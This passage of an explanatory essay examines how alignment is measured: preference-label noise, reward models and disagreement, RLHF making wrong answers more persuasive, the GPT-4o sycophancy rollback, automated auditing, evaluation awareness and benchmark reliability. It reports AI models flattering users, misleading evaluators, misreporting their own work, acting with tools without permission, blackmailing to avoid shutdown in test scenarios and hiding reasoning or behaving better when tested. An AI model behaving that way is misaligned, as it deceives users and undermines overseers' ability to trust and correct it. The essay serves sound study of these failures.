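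These reassuring results depend on evaluators' errors being unrelated to the answers. If evaluators tend to overlook the merits of one type of answer, that type will lose comparisons it should win, no matter how many labels developers collect.

### What cleaning HH-RLHF revealed

Much open research on RLHF uses HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic. Some labellers chose the more helpful of two replies and others the less harmful. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge about 76,000 of the training pairs four times each, disregarding the original labels.

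| GPT-4's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the label at least three times in four | 51,714 |
| Disagreed at least three times in four | 20,938 |
| Split two against two | 2,368 |
| Chosen reply was toxic | 634 |
| The two replies were identical | 548 |
| One reply was empty | 54 |

Pairs with identical or empty replies are clearly defective, but they make up less than 1% of the data. Toxic replies are also rare, though one test set, on harmlessness, had 903 of them in about 2,300 pairs.

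The 27% of training labels that GPT-4 reversed are harder to interpret. The team prompted GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas the original labellers had judged one or the other. Some reversals may therefore reflect the different criteria, while others may be near-ties or GPT-4's own mistakes. Among test pairs where GPT-4 gave a clear verdict, it reversed 24% of labels in one helpfulness set and 45% in another, so no single error rate describes the whole dataset.

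Liu, Yi and colleagues also trained two language models with DPO, one on the original data and one on the data GPT-4 had cleaned. The model trained on the cleaned data scored higher, but the scores came from Starling-34B, one of a family of models developed with AI feedback. If Starling-34B rates responses much as GPT-4 does, it would have scored that model higher whether or not people preferred its responses.

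### Disagreement and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the labeller's identity and, once a developer has merged helpfulness and harmlessness data, which of the two the labeller was told to judge. They also proved that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an answer to one of the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower.

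Their example is an assistant for US college applicants that can offer information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and 20% have low incomes, and that they value three answers as follows.

| Answer | Value to high-income users | Value to low-income users | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
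| Interview advice | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Grant information | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

Everyone prefers essay advice to interview advice, and 80% prefer it to grant information, so its Borda count, the average of those two win rates, is 0.9. Grant information has the highest average value but wins only 20% of its comparisons, so the reward model ranks it last. If grant information were worth 2,000 to low-income students instead of 20, the ranking would stay the same, because they would make the same choices. Testing the model on more users like these wouldn't reveal a problem either, because no other fixed ranking of the three answers would match more of their labels.

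Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They do not conclude that the average is always the better guide, since it would give great weight to a small group with extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

The Borda count does not always follow the majority either. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers with 60% of the vote, so its Borda count is 0.6. B loses to A with 40% of the vote but beats C every time, so its count is 0.7, and the reward model scores B above A. On test comparisons between A and B, the model would match only 40% of the labels. If labellers had not seen C, which nobody ranks first, the model would have scored A above B.

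Labellers could exploit this. If A's supporters pretended to like C better than B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also gives a reason to be cautious about the comparison with voting. An election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous number of related answers, and the model changes as developers collect more data. The theorem therefore describes how reward models tend to behave more reliably than it predicts any particular model's scores.

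A reward model can at least estimate where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of values for each answer instead of one score. They calculated what share of the variation in value the answer itself explained. In one version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 when they combined the two. The lower share reflected the conflict between the two halves, even though the model had no data on whether each labeller had been asked to judge helpfulness or harmlessness.

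This helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. When another version of the new method judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, it made this mistake for 13% of them, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Such caution would probably not help the grant information, because people disagree about that answer more than about the other two, so a cautious score would push it down further. A developer would have to notice the disagreement and decide how to handle it, which raises the question of whose values should count.

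### When the right answer depends on the person

Some disagreement disappears once the judge knows who is asking. *Personalized RewardBench* tests this with 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a list of what the asker wanted to know. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the list and another to avoid it. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. But on a five-point scale for meeting the asker's criteria, the first kind averaged about 4.9 and the second about 1.5.

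Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 17 general-purpose judges and reward models, was right on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject, when it had no information about the person. It was right on 98% to 99% when given the person's own criteria. The labels are therefore consistent, and the judge erred mostly because it lacked information. But the higher figure overstates how well the judge would do on real answers, because the same model had written the test answers to fit or avoid those criteria, and real answers rarely differ so clearly.

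Real systems would have to infer the criteria from what a person has written before, which is much harder. Adding people's past questions directly to the prompt made reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn that history into a list of likely criteria restored the lost accuracy and often added a little more, but accuracy stayed far below 98%.

Knowing more about a person does not guarantee a better answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. When the model was told to use these facts where relevant, people preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the plain one 41.9%. When it was told to use them as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

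### Errors that many people share

Shared errors are the most dangerous kind for RLHF, because training can push the model to exploit them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real evaluators. They chose tasks with known right answers to measure approval and correctness separately. In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code that a full set of tests could check.

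The team trained models with PPO in three settings. Two were for reading, with one reward model trained on human judgements of such arguments and the other on general Chatbot Arena votes. The third was for programming, where the team had too little human data to train a reward model. They had found that people usually check code with a few simple tests, so they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests. Then 35 readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten per program, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

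| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any setting, so a developer who relied on these evaluators would have recorded an improvement that did not exist. In the first setting, the evaluators did worse than chance. Carelessness alone does not explain their errors, since the programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled code that failed the full tests but passed the tests the evaluators wrote.

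Adding evaluators would not solve this. If each evaluator has a 65% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of five accepts it about 76% of the time. Voting reduces errors only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

However, the experiment has serious weaknesses. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique based on the original code, found that the reading model received only the first part of each story. In about 87% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

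The critics reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team stands by its claim and argues that hiding the story from the reward model was realistic, because people with little time cannot check a long document either.

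In the experiment, training made wrong answers more persuasive, and people were fooled. This is good evidence of what can happen when the source of reward cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, but poor evidence of how often it happens in a well-built system, where being right is often the easiest way to earn the reward. Even the critics accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, such as OpenAI's thumbs-up data.

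### What AI labels fix and what they carry over

Lambert says a typical contract for several batches of human labels costs about $500,000, and that much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and supplier refine the task. Many developers therefore have a language model supply the labels, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

AI labels are much less noisy than human labels. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of samples, while people agreed on close to 80% of the same samples. Agreement between people and models was also around 80% and reached 90% for one pairing. But agreement between models only shows that they are consistent, and models with similar training can make the same mistakes. Models also tend to do best where people already agree and need them least. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*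 (2026), all five human judges agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the AI judge matched the human verdict most closely where people agreed most.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found signs of a bias that AI systems share. It compared an open reward model trained on HH-RLHF and other data with an earlier version that had not been trained on HH-RLHF. Training on the dataset raised agreement with its labels from 57% to 74%, so the later version still disagreed with 26% of the labels it was trained on. Both versions disagreed with the label on 18% of all pairs, and only the later version disagreed on another 8%.

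GPT-4 Turbo then marked which replies were helpful and which were harmless. Its marks were the same for both replies in 73% of pairs. Where they differed, they agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo, which different organisations had trained independently, therefore disagreed with many of the same human labels.

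Perhaps those labels were mistakes. Revel and colleagues found that the reward model was more likely to contradict a label when the rejected reply had good qualities or the chosen one had bad qualities, and that many pairs were almost impossible to tell apart. But GPT-4 Turbo also supplied the descriptions of the replies, so this evidence is not independent. Alternatively, the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may share a notion of helpfulness that differs from the labellers'. Revel and colleagues think this is likely, and warn that using language models to assess the alignment of other language models risks circularity. If developers replace the human labels with GPT-4's, the reward model's agreement with its labels will rise under either explanation.

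AI labels can also hide real disagreement. If people split 80 to 20 over whether to include grant information, some of the human labels will record the minority's preference. An AI labeller that always picks the majority's answer turns the split into 100 to 0, so a method for detecting hidden context will find none.

An AI labeller is especially weak where only the user can say which answer is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge with access to users' stored facts correctly predicted their clear preferences 59.6% of the time. It chose personalised answers much more often than the users did. A simple model trained on fewer than 300 of these clear preferences was right 72.8% of the time when tested on users outside its training data.

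## Why is the finished model also hard to judge?

A developer who doubts a reward model's accuracy score can instead test the model trained with it. Before a release, companies run many tests on the finished model, ask experts to use it, and try it on a small share of users. In April 2025, OpenAI did all of this with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and still had to withdraw the update within days.

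### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the update, which the company finished rolling out on April 25. The new model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

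The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better use of ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. OpenAI often tests such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

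Separate tests can miss this. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 1.0 in total reward, and each of two changes cuts that lead by 0.6. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.4, so training still favours it. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the button presses, and that this model was too easy to overoptimise. He also quotes John Schulman, lead author of the PPO paper, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.

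Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and chat generally showed good results. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, discourages it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the good results, and it launched the model.

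The A/B test misled OpenAI most directly. It probably recorded users' reactions correctly, but one of its measures, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, was also one of the model's training rewards. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on that measure whether or not it helped people. Averages can also hide a serious fault. Lambert suggests that the new model may have been a better assistant in most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI said it had not focused on how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

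The offline tests may have been right about everything they measured, but none of them measured sycophancy. The only warning came from the expert testers, and OpenAI overruled them. That decision was less careless than it now looks because, as Lambert points out, slightly odd models are common and it is hard to tell what is wrong with one. But the good scores were not evidence against the testers' warning, since no test covered the fault they had half noticed.

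By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT gives the model), and on April 28 it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and a bad personality can block a launch, even if the A/B results are good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. The sycophancy tests will help with a fault OpenAI already knows about, but the willingness to act on testers' judgement probably matters more for faults nobody has thought of, though someone still has to decide how much unease is enough to stop a launch.

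### The release OpenAI stopped in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor test results. It had been due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

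These faults come partly from a strength. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence raises a score for finished tasks, so the model's average across all tests could have risen despite these faults. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) points out that users need to know whether an agent's account of its own actions is reliable. If it isn't, user feedback also becomes less useful, because people who rely on that account will approve of work the agent never did.

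In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress. By September 2026, it described a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that GPT-6 Astra, the version before 6.1, had to go through before the company's own staff could use the model. So alignment results had gained much more influence over releases.

The decision is still limited evidence about the tests. OpenAI was under pressure at the time. A week earlier, it had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and the announcement came a day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump. It is also easier to show that a model does worse than its predecessor on the same tests than to show that either is good enough.

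### Public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is independent of the companies whose models it ranks. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper led by the research group Cohere Labs, argued that the leaderboard gave a few large companies an advantage by letting them test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

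This is best-of-N applied to whole models. If all 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 8 points, the highest rating will be about two standard errors, or 16 points, above the true value. New votes after the release can remove this error, but they cannot help if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, but the public version ranked 32nd when it was added.

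The other advantage was data. The team estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights had received about 30% between them. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer with more of the data can therefore fit its model to this kind of test, and the gain may not carry over to other uses.

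The paper comes from Cohere, which has competing models on the leaderboard, and LMArena, the organisation behind the site, disputed parts of it. After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena said it was revising its policies. Its default ranking now adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, so headings and extra paragraphs help a model less. The adjustment doesn't correct for flattery or for errors that voters don't notice.

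Benchmarks with fixed answers need outside checking too. In recent reviews, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, marked one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge another four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Model judges

Developers often use a language model to grade the finished model because human grading is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested early judges for two biases, one towards longer answers and one towards their own. To test the first, the team padded 23 answers containing lists with a reworded copy of each list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude wrongly preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. To test the second, the team compared the judges' verdicts with human ones. GPT-4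 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude about 25 points higher, but there was too little data to establish that the judges favoured their own work.

A preference for length can change a ranking even when the judge is strong. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) compared the normal answers of a version of GPT-4 with the answers it gave when told to be brief or wordy. Its win rate was 22.9% when brief and 64.3% when wordy. The paper then used a statistical model to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. This correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6% and raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction needs care where length is part of the task, since a complete answer may have to be longer than an incomplete one.

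A judge's bias towards its own output is harder to measure, since a strong model's answers may actually be better. Researchers need an independent judgement of quality to tell bias from accurate grading. Epoch AI's staff provided one in November 2026, when they tested models on their own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that models rated their own output above even better work by people. A model with this bias could reinforce its own habits if it supplied the reward or graded its successor.

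A judge has less room for bias when it knows the right answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark answers to simple questions, and gave it the correct answer or a rubric each time. The team works at Google and was testing Google's models among others, so it had a competitor's model, Claude Fable 5.2, audit the marking. Claude flagged only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct or defensible. This suggests that the judge rejected few good answers, but it is weaker evidence that the judge accepted few bad ones. A bias towards Gemini would raise Gemini's scores most by leading the judge to accept its bad answers.

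### Automated auditing

Fixed questions are a poor way to look for dangerous behaviour, because a model may misbehave only after a long exchange or in an unusual situation. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes automated auditing, in which one language model, the auditor, looks for such behaviour in another. Researchers give the auditor a scenario, such as one where the tested model is a shopping assistant on the dark web, or faces a shutdown that it could prevent only by harming people. The auditor plays out the scenario and tries to get the model to misbehave. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and rates what the tested model did.

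The main advantage is scale, because researchers can investigate many situations without writing out every conversation. The auditor can also adapt to what the tested model does. Anthropic released an open-source auditing tool called Petri in October 2025 and reported a first trial with 111 scenarios and 14 models.

Leike calls automated auditing the best overall measure of alignment, though "very imperfect". By this measure, Anthropic's models improved quickly during 2025. Sonnet 4.5 (September) was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (both May), and Opus 4.5 (November) was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5. Leike also says that fixed tests and users' impressions showed the same trend, which makes it less likely that the improvement was only an artefact of the audits. He argues from these results that alignment looks solvable, at least while people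 can still read and understand what models write.

One weakness is that Anthropic also uses the audits to guide its training. To stop models from taking harmful actions as agents, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, the company made new training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for reward models. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in its tests. The models may well have learned to avoid such behaviour in general, but some of the fall could come from training on situations that resemble the tests. Measuring how much requires new scenarios.

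An audit that finds no misbehavior can also miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in none of 111 independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of misbehavior in conversations of that kind is still about 2.7%. If it misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, an audit of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of catching it. The auditor can improve the odds by deliberately looking for trouble, but the failure rate in those conversations is then not the rate that ordinary users would encounter.

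The judge's errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 transcripts. The judge catches nine of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts, or about 100. Only about 8% of its flags are correct. Two models that misbehave in 0.1% and 0.05% of transcripts would get almost the same number of flags, and researchers would have to read the flagged transcripts to tell the models apart.

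It can also be unclear what a flagged transcript means. In the Petri trial, some models tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional company they worked for, even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models were responding to the pattern of the story more than to any harm in it. A count of such reports would therefore be a poor guide to the models' ethics. Language models also fill all three roles, and they may share blind spots. If an auditor doesn't recognise flattery as a fault, it won't test for it, and a judge with the same blind spot won't mark it down.

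### Evaluation awareness

Evaluators who test a model's behaviour assume that it would act the same way outside the test. This assumption is doubtful if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model may have learned that harmful requests in artificial settings are usually tests, and that refusing them earns a high reward. Its test results could then look better than its behaviour in use, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

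The effect on a measurement depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes:

measured rate = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₂

Here a is the share of test conversations in which the model recognises the test, m₁ is how often it misbehaves in those conversations, and m₂ is how often it misbehaves in the rest. Suppose two models both misbehave 5% of the time when they don't recognise a test and never when they do. If the older model recognises 10% of tests, its measured rate is 4.5%. If the newer one recognises 70%, its measured rate is 1.5%. The newer model looks three times as safe, but the two would behave alike in real use.

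To estimate the effect, researchers need to know how often a model recognises tests and whether recognition changes its behaviour. The simplest evidence is a remark in the model's written reasoning that a situation looks artificial. Counting these remarks gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. With white-box methods, researchers look for patterns in the model's internal activity that differ between obvious tests and ordinary requests, weaken those patterns and run the test again. If misbehaviour rises sharply, awareness of the test probably improved the original result. The inference is imperfect, because weakening a pattern can also disturb other behaviour.

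Leike says that Anthropic saw early signs of evaluation awareness and used white-box methods to estimate its impact. While developing Opus 4.5, the company found and removed a training dataset that had caused much of this awareness. The finished model was less aware of being tested and also less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding a lot of misbehaviour, the measured rate should have risen when awareness fell. It fell instead, which supports Leike's view that awareness played a small part in the improvement during 2025, although other changes to the model could have lowered the rate at the same time. He limits this conclusion to Anthropic's models.

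GPT-6 Astra raised the question again in September 2026. OpenAI described it at launch as the world's most aligned model, but the AI publication Transformer reported that it was also remarkably aware of being evaluated and might therefore be behaving well in order to pass. The model was also harder to monitor than earlier ones and could leave incriminating information out of its visible reasoning. This weakens the evidence from written reasoning in particular, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. A model that can recognize tests has a reason to behave better in them than elsewhere, so a bad result, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's, is usually more trustworthy than a good one.

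Developers can also make tests more like ordinary use. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that OpenAI published in June. A new model replies in place of the old one in past conversations that have been processed to protect users' privacy. OpenAI found that this improved its estimates of how GPT-5 series models would behave after release, and made the models less likely to recognise a test. It also helped OpenAI discover, before launch, a fault it calls calculator hacking. For agents that write code, the method simulates the results of tool calls so that the model cannot affect real systems.

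Replayed conversations have limits. Their users were reacting to an earlier model, so the conversations cannot show how a person would respond as a new model's flattery builds up over many exchanges. They also contain few examples of uses that only the new model makes possible. Evaluators must still decide what to look for in the replies. Realistic conversations might have contained plenty of sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI would have needed a measure of it to notice.

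### High scores and dependable work

Even when a test is well made and a model's answers reflect its real ability, the score can overstate how dependable the model is. Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on one try, averaged over many questions. But someone handing a routine task to a model needs to know whether it will get the task right every time, even when the wording changes.

Kelly and colleagues measured this in November 2026 with 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but have, for example, different names or a different layout. The team ran each of 18 models six times on every question, without search or other tools.

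The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The same models averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, the calculated probability of answering all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each (16 correct answers in a row). Their scores on this measure ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five got at least one of the 16 tries right in every family, so they had some ability on every kind of task but did not always answer correctly.

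The calculation for a single question shows how strict this is. If a model is right on c of its six tries, the chance that four tries picked from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but its score for four correct tries is only 5/15, or 33%. With four correct tries out of six, it falls to 1/15, or about 7%.

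The errors were also unevenly spread. If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure was far higher because the leading models were perfect on most families and failed repeatedly on a few. Visual perception tasks accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on text. For a user, a 97% average may therefore mean near-certain success with one kind of task and frequent failure with another.

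Four people each answered the original question in every family and were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores, so the benchmark does not show that people are more accurate than the models. They did not answer the variants or repeat the questions, so there is no human figure to compare with 85.8%. The benchmark also includes only questions that at least one model from an earlier group got wrong, so the leading models are probably more reliable on simple questions in general than on these. The benchmark does show that two models with nearly the same average can differ considerably in consistency.

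It also shows how much checking even simple questions need. The team began its final selection with 315 families and dropped 64 because too few people could solve the original question. It then removed 115 of the remaining 251, or 46%, after an audit for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. Without such an audit, a benchmark could easily penalise models for flaws in its questions or reference answers.

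*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test closer to real work. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, and graders held their work to the standard they expect of people. The October round covered 11 tasks and six models. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

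Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two were roughly tied at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. On Epoch's own work, however, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

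Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models can do better on benchmarks than at useful work. Benchmark designers often choose questions that separate new models from older ones, and do not compare either with people. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the benchmark. A research article has no answer key, and a grader has to know the subject to notice when the article misses the main point.

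Eleven tasks at one organisation are too few to rank models for other kinds of work, and the graders' standards are partly a matter of taste. A different employer might have found a smaller gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or the opposite order. Hand-grading also takes more effort than an ordinary benchmark, so a developer could not use it on every version of a model during training. The developer can hand-grade a few candidates near the end, but bases most earlier decisions on easier, less reliable measures.

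## What is the case for treating alignment as engineering?

Developers base most of their training decisions on measures they know to be unreliable. One proposed remedy is to treat alignment as an engineering discipline rather than a collection of tricks. The measurement problems are a strong argument against relying on tricks but a weaker one for engineering, partly because people use "engineering" to mean two quite different things.

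A trick, in this sense, is a change that a developer keeps because a score rose. It may work very well, but the developer doesn't know why and so can't say when it will stop working. A bridge engineer, by contrast, starts with a stated requirement, such as the load the bridge must carry, and knows the tolerances, meaning how far the steel can vary in strength before the bridge is unsafe. The engineer also has a model of how beams fail, gives the design to independent checkers, and changes the design rules when a bridge somewhere collapses. A similar requirement for a reward model might state how far a policy can move from its starting point before the scores stop matching people's judgement. A benchmark score doesn't include this limit. If somebody works out when a trick fails, it can become sound engineering without being changed.

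### What a bag of tricks can do

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call their work in *Skywork-Reward* a "bag of tricks", and it was very successful. The team at Skywork AI gathered about 378,000 public preference pairs, discarded nearly four-fifths of them and trained two reward models on the rest. The table gives scores on RewardBench, with an older and larger public dataset for comparison.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
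|---|---|---|
| Older public mixture, 700,000 pairs | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Skywork's pool before filtering, 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Skywork's filtered set, 80,000 pairs | 92.5 | 93.8 |

The larger model ranked first on the leaderboard. Most of the gain over the older mixture came from the choice of sources. Filtering added only about a point, though it also removed most of the data.

Some of the filtering steps were ad hoc tricks. In most of the data pool, language models had written the prompts and answers, and the reward model ArmoRM had scored the answers. ArmoRM often scored an 8-billion-parameter model's answers above those of 70-billion-parameter models. The team suspected a bias, so they subtracted 0.1 from every score in the small model's set and 0.05 from every score in one of the larger models' sets, which put the sets in the order they expected. This worked, and they did not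 look for better offsets.

They also tried adding safety examples with prompts designed to trick a model. Adding all of them harmed the reward model's general judgement more than it improved safety. Adding only the ones that an earlier version already judged correctly improved safety and barely harmed general judgement. It is not at all obvious why examples the model could already handle should be the useful ones. The team then tested seven alternatives to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. None beat its average score of 93.8, though the closest reached 93.7. The team left the reasons to future research.

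Liu and colleagues worked carefully. They compared several options while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed, reported their failures and released their data, which many other teams then used. But their evidence was nearly always a RewardBench score, which in the end was not enough. When they removed training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, the scores rose by about half a point, although removing leaked questions would normally lower them. The team guessed that the removed pairs expressed different preferences from the benchmark's. Further filtering raised the larger model's score to 96.8, but they held that version back for more testing because they couldn't tell whether it was a better source of reward or had overfitted to the benchmark.

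*Skywork-Reward-V2*, by much of the same team, gives good reason for that caution. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 were built directly or indirectly on the same base model or had very similar training data. RewardBench scores had risen from about 80 to over 90 without consistent gains on other benchmarks. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 94.3 on RewardBench and averages 67.4 on six other benchmarks. A successor with 0.6 billion parameters scores lower on RewardBench, at 85.2, but averages slightly higher on the other six, at 68.6.

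The team trained the successors with the same Bradley-Terry loss but changed how it chose the data. People labelled a reference set under a written protocol. The team tested each version of the reward model on that set, searched a large pool for examples like those the model had got wrong, and had language models label them using the human labels as a guide. The team repeated this eight times before extending the process to millions of pairs. This is closer to engineering, because known failures determined what to change next. The evidence that it worked still comes mainly from benchmarks, though from seven instead of one.

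### The alchemy debate

Machine-learning researchers were arguing about their use of tricks well before RLHF was applied to chatbots. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won the "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading conference in the field. Rahimi used the acceptance speech to compare machine learning to alchemy, which had also produced many practical discoveries. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises the complaint that researchers were using more and more tricks that worked well in practice but that they understood very poorly.

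In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He warned that demanding theory first could do damage. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years because they lacked mathematical guarantees, even though the networks worked.

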